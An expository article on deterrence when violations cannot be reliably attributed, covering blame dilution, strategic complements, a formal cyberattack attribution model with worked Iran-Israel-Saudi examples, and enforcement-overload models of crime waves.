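# How one violation changes the blame on others when several actors are suspects

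## How suspicion is divided among several possible culprits

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. The threat is easiest to carry out when everyone can see who committed the act. Often, though, a victim, court or regulator knows that a violation (an act that a rule, threat or promise aims to prevent) has occurred but not which of several actors committed it. Intrusions into computer networks are the usual example. The same problem arises when several factories line a polluted river, when any of several rival armed factions could have planted a bomb, and when any of several AI developers could have carried out a training run that all of them had promised to forgo. How much people blame each suspect then depends partly on what they believe about the others, so a change in one actor's conduct can affect which violations the others can commit without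 being punished.

In the early 2000s, hackers broke into a series of secure American military networks and took Army helicopter specifications, the Air Force's flight-planning software and schematics for a NASA Mars orbiter. Experts suspected the Chinese government of the breach, later known as Titan Rain. But the hackers could also have been Chinese civilians acting on their own, or another state that made its digital traces point to China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) recounts that the United States did not retaliate, although its leaders had typically vowed swift retaliation for foreign attacks.

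Holding back can be perfectly sensible. The punisher, meaning whoever sees the evidence and decides whom to punish, gains something by hitting the guilty party. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, whose model of cyberattack is the best-known treatment of the problem, mention disrupting an attack in progress, building a reputation that prevents later ones, and satisfying a taste for vengeance. Hitting an innocent party has a cost, and between states the cost may include a new conflict with a country that had done nothing. Write b for the benefit of punishing the guilty, c for the cost of punishing the innocent, and s for suspicion, the probability the punisher gives to one actor's guilt after seeing the evidence. Punishment is worthwhile when

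s × b > (1 − s) × c, that is, when s > c / (b + c).

If a mistaken punishment does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the punisher needs suspicion above two thirds. If it does nine times as much, the threshold rises to 90%. Günther (2026) applies similar reasoning to courts in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, arguing that judges should minimise the expected harm from injustice and deriving from this a threshold of belief for finding someone guilty. Any threshold trades wrongful punishments against unpunished violations. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) describes this trade-off for a military alliance as one between the credibility of its threat and the risk of escalation after a false positive.

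A would-be violator considers how likely the evidence is to push suspicion above the same threshold. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that an attacker can never be sure of staying hidden, and that this risk makes deterrence in cyberspace possible.

Evidence can mislead the punisher in three ways, which Baliga and colleagues separate because they affect deterrence differently. A false alarm is evidence of a violation when none took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but it was a simulation by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired. A detection failure is a violation the punisher does not notice. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage.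 Misidentification occurs when evidence of a real violation points to the wrong actor. In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic appeared to originate, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### Bayes' rule with four suspects

Suppose that only actors A, B, C and D can commit a certain violation, that each violation has a single culprit, and that all four are equally likely to be the culprit. Every violation produces evidence pointing to exactly one of them. It points to the true culprit 70% of the time and to each of the other three 10% of the time. For now, there are no false alarms or detection failures.

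Bayes' rule gives the suspicion that should attach to A when the evidence points to A. Multiply the prior probability that A did it by the probability of this evidence if A did it, and divide by the total probability of this evidence over all four suspects:

(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7.

Suppose each suspect commits ten violations. The evidence then points to A for seven of A's own violations and for one each by B, C and D. A committed seven of those ten violations, so suspicion of A is 70%.

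If B becomes three times as likely to violate while the others stay the same, A's own violations still produce seven accusations against A, but B's thirty violations now produce three false accusations against A instead of one. The evidence then points to A twelve times, correctly in seven of them, so suspicion of A is about 58%. When the evidence points to B, suspicion of B is higher than before, because 21 of the 24 accusations against B are now correct.

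| Violations by A, B, C, D | Suspicion of A when the evidence points to A | Suspicion of B when the evidence points to B |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 7 of 10 = 70% | 7 of 10 = 70% |
| 10, 30, 10, 10 | 7 of 12 = 58% | 21 of 24 = 87.5% |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 21 of 30 = 70% | 21 of 30 = 70% |

A violates equally often and leaves the same traces in the top and middle rows. Yet a punisher who needs suspicion above two thirds would act on evidence against A in the top row but not in the middle one. Blame dilution is this fall in suspicion of one actor when another becomes more likely to have committed the violation.

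The effect is abrupt when the suspects know the punisher's bar, but real punishers seldom announce it. Suppose the suspects think the bar is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The chance that the punisher acts against a suspect then equals the suspicion of that suspect. When B triples its rate, A's overall risk of punishment for committing a violation falls from 52% to 43%, while B's rises from 52% to 69%. (These figures include the small chance that the punisher acts against a suspect to whom the evidence does not point.) If A was close to indifferent about violating before, the nine-point drop may be enough to make it do so.

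B's conduct also makes A worse off, since the evidence now points to A twelve times instead of ten, and wrongly in five of those cases instead of three. A may well resent this, but it cannot prevent the false accusations by behaving well. A controls only whether to add a violation of its own, and Baliga and colleagues point out that A's incentives depend on the risk that follows from that choice.

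In the bottom row of the table, all four suspects triple their violations, and each remains exactly as suspect as before. This is because each suspect's share of the blame depends on its rate of violation relative to the others.

False alarms change this result slightly. If the evidence also points to A on four occasions in the same period when nobody did anything, suspicion of A drops from 70% to 50%, or 7 in 14. If all four suspects then triple their violations and the number of false alarms stays the same, it rises to about 62%, or 21 in 34. A general rise in violations makes each accusation more believable because a smaller share of the accusations are false alarms.

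An actor's violations reduce suspicion of the others only if people notice them, or at least believe the actor commits them. If half of B's thirty violations leave no trace, the evidence points to A 10.5 times on average, and suspicion of A falls only to 67%.

Better evidence shrinks this effect. If the evidence points to the true culprit 97% of the time and to each of the other suspects 1% of the time, suspicion of A falls only from 97% to about 95% when B triples its rate of violations. With perfect evidence, the prior probabilities no longer matter, and each suspect is blamed only for its own acts.

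The prior probabilities are difficult to establish because they depend on beliefs about how often each suspect commits violations that nobody can prove. Investigators can at least examine the traces of a particular intrusion. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* lists the attacker's techniques, the malware, the servers that controlled it and the likely motive. In the essay *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky note that adversaries with a reputation for being active or capable become more suspect after any attack that is hard to attribute. So a reputation can shelter others from suspicion even if it is out of date, while a real increase in violations shelters no one until the punisher suspects it. A fixed habit of blaming certain suspects also shelters the others. Wolitzky told MIT News, in *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*,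 that if his first instinct after every cyberattack were to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. He made the same point about firms polluting a river, where singling out one for punishment can embolden the others to continue.

### Strategic complements and substitutes

Economists use two terms to describe how one actor's choice changes what another wants to do. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced them in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), a paper about firms that compete in more than one market. Violations are strategic complements when more violation by one actor makes the others want to violate more, and strategic substitutes when it makes them want to violate less.

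When two actors, A and B, can each comply or violate, the test compares A's gain from violating instead of complying in two cases. It subtracts the gain when B complies from the gain when B violates. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary, 2026) defines a game as one of complements if this difference is never negative for any player, and as one of substitutes if it is never positive. In both tables below, A's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers are invented, and only their differences matter.

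Violations as complements:

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A violates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A loses 1 by violating if B complies (3 against 4), but gains 2 by violating if B violates (2 against 0). B's violation therefore raises A's incentive to violate by 3, and A's violation has the same effect on B. The table has two stable outcomes, one where both comply and one where both violate. This is the structure of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and each is tempted to leave for a hare if the other seems likely to go.

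Violations as substitutes:

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A violates | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here A gains 2 by violating if B complies but loses 1 if B also violates, so B's violation lowers A's incentive to violate by 3. In each stable outcome, exactly one of them violates. This matches hawk-dove, a contest in which aggression benefits a player whose opponent is timid but harms both players when both are aggressive. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020) gives the stag hunt as a standard case of complements and hawk-dove as a standard case of substitutes.

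The classification depends on what counts as "more". Neary observes that with only two players, swapping the names of one player's actions turns either kind of game into the other. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, describe this as a convenient trick for analysing two competing firms. The trick fails when three suspects all affect one another, because reversing every relationship would require renaming the actions of exactly one member of each pair, and with three suspects at least one pair must have both members renamed or neither. "More" therefore has to mean "more violation" for every suspect.

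### Three routes by which violations spread

When violations are complements, a rise in one actor's violations causes others to violate more. At least three mechanisms can produce this contagion, so finding it is not enough to identify the mechanism. Under blame dilution, one actor's violations draw suspicion towards it, which makes the others less suspect when evidence turns up against them. Under enforcement overload, violations exceed a fixed capacity to investigate or punish, so each violator is less likely to be punished. Under competitive pressure, an actor that keeps a rule falls behind rivals that break it, whether or not anyone is punished.

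One way to distinguish competitive pressure from blame dilution is to compare payoffs. In the table of complements above, B's violation lowers A's payoff by four points if A complies but by only one if A violates. The larger loss from complying indicates competitive pressure. Blame dilution would raise the payoff from violating and leave the payoff from complying roughly unchanged. Baliga and colleagues exclude competitive pressure from their model by assuming that no attacker's payoff depends directly on whether another attacks.

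Overload and dilution both encourage violations by lowering the risk of punishment, but their effects differ if all four suspects triple their violations. Suspicion of each stays at 70%, so dilution gives nobody a new reason to violate. Overload does, because an agency that can pursue only 40 cases now reaches only a third of the 120, however clear the evidence in each.

The right remedy depends on how one violation leads to others. Adding investigators relieves an overloaded agency, but it does little about dilution if the additional files contain the same ambiguous traces. To counter dilution, the punisher needs to obtain evidence that better distinguishes the suspects or restrain the actor behind whom the others hide. Even then, Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in attribution weaken deterrence. Competitive pressure is harder to reduce with either more investigators or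 better evidence, because a developer losing customers to a rule-breaking rival may have a reason to break the rule too, even when both it and the regulator know who broke it first. That reason disappears only if the developer's rivals stop or punishment takes away what they gained.

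## The cyberattack model in which one aggressor emboldens the rest

The examples above changed only B's conduct, but in practice the others would respond. If A violates more because B draws suspicion away from it, the punisher has to reconsider both, and A may then draw a little suspicion away from B. Finding where these adjustments settle requires a model in which the suspects and the punisher all choose, each anticipating the others. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) built an early formal model that combines the technical and strategic sides of attribution, and worked out when it is rational to tolerate a cyberattack and when it is better to blame someone publicly. Baliga and colleagues modeled any number of potential attackers facing a single punisher so that they could study how a change in one attacker affects the rest.

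### Players, timing and payoffs

The game has n attackers, whom the model calls attackers even if they don't attack, and one punisher, who is also the victim. It has two stages.

First, with probability γ (gamma), one of the n attackers gets an opportunity to attack and either attacks or holds back. Each attacker is equally likely to get the opportunity. With probability 1 − γ, nobody gets one. Second, the punisher sees evidence e, which represents everything it knows about where an attack came from, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It does not see who had the opportunity or whether they attacked. One possible value of e is the null signal, which means that nothing looks unusual.

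Two sets of probabilities describe how good the evidence is. πᵢ(e) is the probability that an attack by attacker i produces evidence e, and π₀(e) is the probability that e appears when nobody has attacked. A detection failure occurs when an attack produces the null signal, and a false alarm occurs when any other signal appears without an attack.

Attacker i gains xᵢ from an attack and loses 1 if it is punished, whether or not it was guilty. An attacker with xᵢ = 0.5 therefore gains half as much from attacking as it would lose from punishment. Because xᵢ measures the benefit of an attack relative to the harm of punishment, it can be higher for a country that punishment hurts less. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive in cyberspace than the United States because it has no vulnerable technology industry for retaliation to disrupt.

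The punisher loses K whenever someone attacks it. Punishing i brings it yᵢ if i is guilty and yᵢ − 1 if i is innocent. Since yᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the punisher gains by punishing a guilty attacker and loses by punishing an innocent one. This assumption sets aside the older question in deterrence theory of whether a victim would carry out its threat even against a known culprit. K is at least as large as any possible yᵢ, so the punisher would always rather suffer no attack than suffer one and punish the culprit. Each attacker knows its own x and the punisher knows its own y, while the others know only how likely each value is.

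### Two cutoffs and a formula for suspicion

Suppose attacker i has an opportunity. Let rᵢ(e) be the probability that the punisher punishes i after seeing evidence e. If i attacks, its expected payoff is xᵢ minus the sum of πᵢ(e) × rᵢ(e) over every possible e. If i holds back, it may still suffer punishment after a false alarm, so its expected payoff is minus the sum of π₀(e) × rᵢ(e). Attacking is therefore worthwhile whenever xᵢ exceeds a cutoff Xᵢ, where Σ means "add up over every possible e":

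Xᵢ = Σ (πᵢ(e) − π₀(e)) × rᵢ(e).

The cutoff is how much attacking raises i's own risk of punishment. If i is punished 60% of the time after attacking and 10% of the time after holding back, the cutoff is 0.5, and i attacks only when the benefit is greater than half the harm of being punished. Its attack rate, pᵢ, is the probability that the benefit of a given opportunity exceeds the cutoff.

The punisher has to estimate how likely each attacker is to be guilty. Before any evidence comes in, the probability that i attacks is γpᵢ/n, because i must first get the opportunity and then take it. Multiplying this by πᵢ(e) gives the probability that i attacks and leaves evidence e. Dividing by the total probability of e, which also includes attacks by the others and false alarms, gives the suspicion of i. Baliga and colleagues write it as βᵢ(e). After multiplying top and bottom by n, the formula is

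βᵢ(e) = γ pᵢ πᵢ(e) / ( n π₀(e) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ (πⱼ(e) − π₀(e)) ),

where Σⱼ means "add up over all the attackers", including i. Without false alarms π₀(e) is zero for all evidence except the null signal, and the formula reduces to i's share of the attacks that produce e. With four attackers and evidence that is right 70% of the time, it gives the same percentages as the table of four suspects above.

Punishing i brings yᵢ minus the probability that i is innocent. So the punisher, too, has a cutoff, and punishes i whenever yᵢ exceeds

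Yᵢ(e) = 1 − βᵢ(e).

A punisher with yᵢ = 1/4 needs suspicion above three quarters to punish an attacker. This is the earlier threshold c / (b + c), with b = yᵢ and c = 1 − yᵢ. The punisher applies the test to each attacker separately, so in principle it could punish two countries for the same intrusion. This cannot happen if its y is always below one half, because the threshold is then above one half, and suspicion cannot exceed one half for two attackers at once.

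In equilibrium, the attack rates determine suspicion, suspicion determines whom the punisher punishes, and the resulting risks of punishment lead the attackers to choose those same attack rates.

### How one attacker's rate affects the others

Suppose attacker j starts to attack more often. In the formula for suspicion of i, the only attack rate in the numerator is i's own, so the numerator stays the same. The denominator grows by γ × (πⱼ(e) − π₀(e)) for each unit increase in pⱼ. Baliga and colleagues assume that an attack by anyone makes each piece of evidence other than the null signal at least as likely as it would be without an attack, so for such evidence the difference in brackets is never negative. Suspicion of i therefore falls, or stays the same if j's attacks do not make the evidence more likely. Suspicion of j rises because j's own rate also appears in its numerator.

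The effect is reversed for the null signal. Attacks make this signal less likely, so when j attacks more often, the denominator shrinks and i becomes slightly more suspect when nothing seems to have happened. To remove this complication, the model makes a second assumption that the null signal never raises suspicion enough for the punisher to act on it.

When the punisher suspects i less, yᵢ must be higher for it to act. This lowers i's risk of punishment and therefore i's cutoff, so i attacks for smaller benefits than before. The punisher's reasoning about who attacked thus makes violations strategic complements here, even though nothing in the attackers' payoffs connects them.

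Attacker j's conduct can also get i punished for things i did not do, just as B's conduct did to A among the four suspects. These punishments do not affect i's decision, because i decides whether to attack only when it has the opportunity, and at that moment nobody else can attack. If the punisher acts against any of the four suspects whenever suspicion exceeds one half, B's surge raises A's punishments from ten to twelve. But A's own violations are punished seven times in ten with or without the surge, so A has no new reason to violate or to hold back.

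If the punisher's bar is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, A can expect ten punishments both before and after B's surge. After the surge, though, fewer of them follow A's own violations, so A has more reason to violate.

So far the cause was a rise in j's attack rate, but j chooses that rate. Baliga and colleagues therefore also ask what happens when an attacker becomes more aggressive, meaning that it becomes more likely to gain a large benefit from attacking. They prove that every attacker's rate then rises or stays the same. The proof starts from the extreme case in which everyone attacks at every opportunity, then lets all of them adjust to one another in rounds until their rates settle. If one attacker has become more aggressive, every rate is at least as high after each round as it would otherwise have been, and so are the final rates. If a punisher becomes keener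 to punish, every attack rate falls or stays the same.

In a small example that is not in the paper, two attackers face one punisher. Every attack leaves evidence that points to the right attacker 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time, and there are no false alarms. The punisher's y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its chance of punishing an attacker equals its suspicion of that attacker. Each attacker's benefit is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When the two attack equally often, an attacker is punished for an attack with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Each therefore attacks only when its benefit exceeds 0.58, which is 42% of the time.

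If the first attacker's benefits double, so that they range from 0 to 2, the equations give it a rate of about 68%. The second attacker's rate rises from 42% to about 49%, although its benefits and traces are unchanged. Its cutoff drops from 0.58 to 0.51 because the punisher now suspects the first attacker more.

The first attacker's own cutoff has gone up from 0.58 to about 0.65, which illustrates another of the paper's results. When attackers' attacks are equally easy to detect and identify, those with more to gain attack more often, but they also face more suspicion, so they wait for larger benefits before attacking. Their attack rates therefore differ less than their motives would suggest. With a common cutoff of 0.58, the two rates would be 71% for the first attacker and 42% for the other, a gap of 29 points. In equilibrium the gap is 19 points.

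This result has the same explanation as Wolitzky's warning to MIT News against always blaming Russia and China. A mild attacker that drew no suspicion could attack freely, so in equilibrium it attacks often enough to draw some. The result depends on the condition about equal evidence, because an aggressive attacker that leaves unusually faint traces may have a lower cutoff than a mild one that is easy to catch.

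### Why there is only one equilibrium

Baliga and colleagues prove that their model always has exactly one equilibrium. Games of complements often have several, as the earlier two-player table did, and models of crime waves rely on this. In the cyberattack model, there cannot be both an equilibrium in which attackers are few and each is easy to single out and another in which everybody attacks and hides in the crowd.

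The proof uses the fact that suspicion depends on how often each attacker attacks relative to the others. Suppose that three attackers had one equilibrium with attack rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and another with rates of 40%, 45% and 50%. The first attacker's rate doubles, while the second's grows by half and the third's by a quarter. The first attacker's share of all attacks therefore rises from 22% to 30%, which makes it at least as suspect as before whatever the evidence, and more suspect for most evidence. The punisher then punishes it at least as often, so its cutoff is at least as high. Since its benefits are unchanged, it cannot also be attacking twice as often, so the two sets of rates cannot both be equilibria.

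The same reasoning applies to any two supposed equilibria in which some attack rates are higher in the second. The attacker whose rate has grown by the largest proportion should be attacking no more than before. False alarms strengthen the argument, because when they are possible, a general rise in attacks makes every attacker more suspect. Some rates may rise while others fall, so the proof compares each equilibrium with the highest one, in which every attacker attacks at least as often as in any other equilibrium. This highest equilibrium must exist when each attacker's best response rises with the others' rates.

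In this model, a wave of attacks cannot start merely because everyone expects one. Something has to change first, such as the benefits of attacking, the quality of the evidence or the punisher's willingness to act, although a modest change can have large effects.

### Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which Iran is the punisher and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the attackers. With equal probability, Israel can attack, Saudi Arabia can attack or nobody can, so γ is 2/3. Iran's evidence takes one of three forms:

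| | No sign of an attack | Points to Israel | Points to Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel attacks | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia attacks | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran fails to detect a third of all attacks. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, since no Israeli attack looks Saudi. An attack that looks Israeli is usually Israeli, but a third of Saudi attacks also look Israeli.

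An attack is worth 1 to Israel four fifths of the time and 1/2 otherwise. It is worth 1 to Saudi Arabia half the time and 1/4 otherwise. Iran's y is always 1/4, so Iran punishes a country only if its suspicion of that country is above 3/4.

In equilibrium, each country attacks only when its benefit is high, so Israel attacks at 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 1/2. One can check this by starting from those rates. When the evidence points to Israel, suspicion of Israel is

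(4/5 × 2/3) / (4/5 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 16/21,

or about 76%. This is just above Iran's bar, so Iran punishes Israel. When the evidence points to Saudi Arabia, suspicion of Saudi Arabia is 100%, and Iran punishes it. An Israeli attack therefore brings punishment two thirds of the time and a Saudi attack one third of the time. Israel's cutoff is 2/3, which lies between its low benefit of 1/2 and its high benefit of 1. Saudi Arabia's cutoff is 1/3, which lies between 1/4 and 1. Both countries hold back when the benefit is low, as the starting rates assumed.

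Now raise Saudi Arabia's low benefit from 1/4 to 1/2 and leave everything else alone. The paper does not work out this case, but it follows from the same equations. Saudi Arabia's cutoff is still 1/3, since Iran still punishes it only after the conclusive evidence. Both of its possible benefits now exceed that cutoff, so it attacks at every opportunity. If Israel went on attacking at its old rate, suspicion of Israel when the evidence points to it would be

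(4/5 × 2/3) / (4/5 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) = 8/13,

or about 62%. That is below the three quarters Iran needs, so Iran stops punishing Israel. With no punishment to fear, Israel attacks even when the benefit is only 1/2, and so it too attacks at every opportunity. Its higher rate brings some of the suspicion back, up to 2/3, but this is still too low for Iran to act.

The change raises the number of periods in which Iran can expect an attack from 13 out of 30 to 20 out of 30. Five of the seven additional attacks are Saudi and follow directly from Saudi Arabia's greater benefit from attacking. The other two are Israeli, although Israel's benefit from an attack has not changed.

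Israel's response looks abrupt because the example allows only two levels of benefit and gives Iran a fixed threshold for punishment. The change is more gradual if Saudi Arabia's low benefit stays at 1/4 but its high benefit becomes more common, so that its attack rate rises slowly from 50%. Suspicion of Israel falls to 3/4, Iran's threshold, when the Saudi rate reaches 8/15, or about 53%. Beyond this point, Iran can no longer justify punishing Israel every time the evidence points to it. But if Iran never punished Israel, Israel would always attack, and suspicion would rise above 3/4 again. In the only stable outcome, Israel attacks one and a half times as often as Saudi Arabia, which keeps suspicion at exactly 3/4, and Iran punishes Israel three times out of four when the evidence points to it. Once the Saudi rate passes two thirds, Israel is already attacking at every opportunity, so suspicion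 falls below 3/4 and stays there.

| Saudi attack rate | Israeli attack rate | Suspicion of Israel when the evidence points to it | Iran's response to that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 76% | always punishes Israel |
| 60% | 90% | 75% | punishes Israel three times in four |
| 100% | 100% | 67% | never punishes Israel |

The top row is the paper's own equilibrium, and the other two come from varying the Saudi rate. The influence runs in only one direction, because one attacker can draw suspicion away from another only if their attacks can look alike. Israeli attacks never produce the conclusive evidence, so suspicion of Saudi Arabia after that evidence remains 100% however often Israel attacks.

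### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues use the same three countries to make a different point. In the original example, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. Suppose Iran learns to detect the attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. It now detects every Israeli attack, but only two thirds appear to come from Israel, and the rest appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

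At the old attack rates, evidence that points to Saudi Arabia would now come from Israeli attacks more often than from Saudi ones, and suspicion of Saudi Arabia would fall from 100% to 5/13, or about 38%. Iran therefore stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. By the same reasoning as before, suspicion of Israel drops to 8/13, Iran stops punishing Israel too, and Israel attacks at every opportunity. Iran now detects a larger share of attacks than it used to but punishes none of them.

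Whether new evidence improves deterrence depends on how it changes suspicion of every attacker. The paper's main result on this covers the case where some of attacker i's attacks, which used to leave evidence that never got i punished, now leave evidence that never gets anyone else punished. Deterrence then improves or stays the same for every attacker. Attacker i faces a greater risk of punishment when it attacks, and the earlier kind of evidence, which i's attacks now leave less often, becomes a better guide to what the others have done.

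The null signal meets both conditions, because nobody is punished after it. Detecting attacks that previously went unnoticed therefore helps if the new evidence never gets the wrong party punished. More surprisingly, it also helps to turn a misleading trace into no trace at all. In the earlier case where Saudi Arabia always attacks, evidence pointing to Israel would be conclusive if Iran failed to notice the Saudi attacks that look Israeli. Iran would then punish Israel after such evidence, and Israel would go back to attacking only when its benefit was high. Saudi Arabia would attack no more than before, because it was never punished for the attacks that Iran now misses.

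Two other improvements are always safe in the model. One is to reduce false alarms, which makes all the remaining evidence more credible. The other is to detect more attacks without changing how well the punisher tells the attackers apart, and this has the same effect. An improvement that deters one attacker also helps deter the others. If Iran learned to recognise a technical feature found only in American attacks, the United States would attack it less. Iran's other adversaries would then become more suspect and attack less too.

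Better evidence can backfire even without blame dilution. Baliga and colleagues give an example with a single attacker, in which the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. If officials find the snippet in an attack, they can be certain that North Korea is responsible. But when an apparent attack comes from North Korean servers without the snippet, they have more reason than before to think it is a false alarm, and they become less willing to respond. In the paper's numerical example, officials find the snippet in only a quarter of attacks, too few for it to deter North Korea on its own, and North Korea's attack rate rises from one quarter to one third. Because there is only one suspect, the increase comes entirely from officials' greater doubt about apparent attacks without the snippet.

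### What the result depends on

The model allows only one attacker an opportunity at a time. This restriction is mild if each attacker's opportunities arrive at random moments, independently of the others', because two will then almost never coincide. Baliga and colleagues add that simultaneous attacks cause no difficulty as long as the gains and losses from each attack add up and the evidence about each is independent. The second condition fails when an investigator finds the same malware in two intrusions, because a clue to one culprit is then also a clue to the other.

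The model also assumes that one attacker has no direct effect on another, through competitive pressure or anything else. This assumption is often doubtful when the attackers are rivals. If the first intruder takes what was worth stealing, a second attack on the same network is worth less, which could cancel some or all of the encouragement the second attacker draws from the first one's aggression. Competitive pressure would instead add to that encouragement.

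Everyone in the model also knows how good the evidence is and correctly anticipates how often the others attack. In the example, if Iran still believed the Saudis attacked at the old rate, its suspicion of Israel would be 16/21 and it would keep punishing Israel. A punisher that secretly improved its evidence could only gain, because the attackers would not adjust. But Baliga and colleagues consider complete secrecy unrealistic, and they expect the model's effects to hold when attackers have a rough idea of what the punisher can see.

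*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models only one attacker, and the uncertainty is about the punisher's strength. The punisher can make unverifiable claims about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria these claims deter the attacker, and in others the punisher gains by luring the attacker into attacking more.

In the basic model, the attackers cannot choose what traces they leave. Baliga and colleagues relax this by letting one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate attackers who are more aggressive, because the punisher already suspects them, or who are easier to imitate, because the false evidence is more likely to look convincing. It also prefers those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. When such an attacker strikes, the evidence nearly always points to it,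 so evidence against it is usually genuine and an impostor's attack can pass as one of its own. The model gives only one attacker this ability because if all of them could imitate one another, there would be several equilibria, each with a different attacker that the others prefer to imitate.

The punisher decides how to respond only after seeing the evidence, when it can no longer prevent the attack. It weighs the satisfaction of hitting the culprit against the harm of hitting the wrong party, and ignores the effect on future attackers. As a result, gaining a weapon can hurt the punisher. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one may weaken it, because a punisher unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of the stronger one, and attackers know this. A punisher that could commit itself beforehand could rule out the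 milder weapon. Under punishment rules fixed in advance, greater aggression by one attacker no longer always emboldens the others.

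## Crime waves and overloaded enforcement

When there are too many offenders, a punisher may fail to punish even those whose guilt it could easily establish. Economists studying ordinary crime described this problem decades before the cyberattack model. Tabarrok (1997) explains in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* that more crime strains the police, congests the courts and overcrowds the prisons, so a smaller proportion of criminals end up behind bars. In *Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality*, Rasmusen (1995) uses the term "overload theory" for the idea that the lower expected penalty then leads to still more crime, and finds an early mention of it in Isaac Ehrlich's 1973 work.

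### Ten firms and two investigations

Suppose ten firms are each deciding whether to break a pollution rule. Breaking it is worth 0.3 to a firm, and the penalty is 1. The regulator can see which firms have broken the rule, but it must investigate a firm before penalising it, and it has staff for only two investigations a year. If more than two firms break the rule, it picks two of them at random.

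If only one or two firms violate, each is certain to pay the penalty. If m firms violate, where m is more than two, each pays with probability 2/m. Violating is therefore worthwhile when 2/m is less than 0.3, which requires at least seven violators.

| Firms violating, including this one | Chance of paying the penalty | Expected gain from violating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | −0.70 |
| 4 | 50% | −0.20 |
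| 6 | 33% | −0.03 |
| 7 | 29% | +0.01 |
| 10 | 20% | +0.10 |

The number of violators is stable only at zero or ten. No firm wants to be the first to violate, and if all ten violate, a firm that stopped would give up an expected gain of 0.1. With six violators, each of them would do better to stop, but with seven, each of the other three firms would do better to join in.

A temporary change can therefore have a permanent effect. Suppose that for one year breaking the rule is worth 1.1, more than the penalty, so all ten firms break it. The next year the gain returns to 0.3, but all ten will keep breaking the rule if each expects the others to. The cyberattack model has only one equilibrium, so attack rates would return to their old level once the benefits did.

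### What connects one crime to another

In the ten-firm example, each violation directly lowers the other violators' risk. In *Breaking the law when others do*, Ferrer (2010) describes this as a benefit that each offender gives the rest, and uses it to explain why people's decisions to break a law are correlated. Ferrer's initial working paper, on neighbourhood crime, finds that the effect can help or hinder enforcement, depending on the crime rate. The ten-firm example suggests why, since a third investigation raises each violator's risk by 33 percentage points when three firms violate, but by only 10 points when ten do.

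Schrag and Scotchmer's *The self-reinforcing nature of crime* (1997) appears to rely on the same connection. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, list it among papers in which congestion produces several equilibria, and Rasmusen lists an earlier version under the overload theory. Courts' beliefs about guilt do matter in Schrag and Scotchmer's *Crime and Prejudice* (1994), which is about character evidence in criminal trials. Rasmusen attributes its multiple equilibria to courts using such evidence to stigmatise defendants. This is closer to blame dilution, but dilution comes from comparing a suspect with other possible culprits, while character evidence concerns what sort of person the defendant is. Convicting people for their character can also weaken deterrence by itself, since someone who expects to be convicted either way has less reason to obey the law.

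Bond and Hagerty's model has two potential offenders and an authority that can investigate only one of them. The authority sees a noisy signal of what each has done and investigates whichever looks worse. The investigation reveals exactly what that person did, and the other escapes punishment. If both commit the same crime, each has a 50% chance of being investigated. If only one does, that person's chance is higher, say 75%. With a penalty of 1, a crime that gains the offender between 0.5 and 0.75 is not worth committing alone but is worth committing if the other person does it too.

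This resembles blame dilution because one person's crime makes the authority less likely to investigate the other. But the uncertainty affects only whom the authority investigates. It never punishes an innocent person, and if it could investigate both, neither person's crime would affect the other's risk.

For Bond and Hagerty, the connection between offenders is also a new reason to punish lesser crimes more lightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe crime is worth 0.55 to the offender and a moderate one 0.275, and that if one person commits each, the moderate offender has a 35% chance of being the one investigated. If both crimes carry a penalty of 1, two severe offenders each expect to gain 0.05. Either would expect a loss from switching to the moderate crime, so neither switches.

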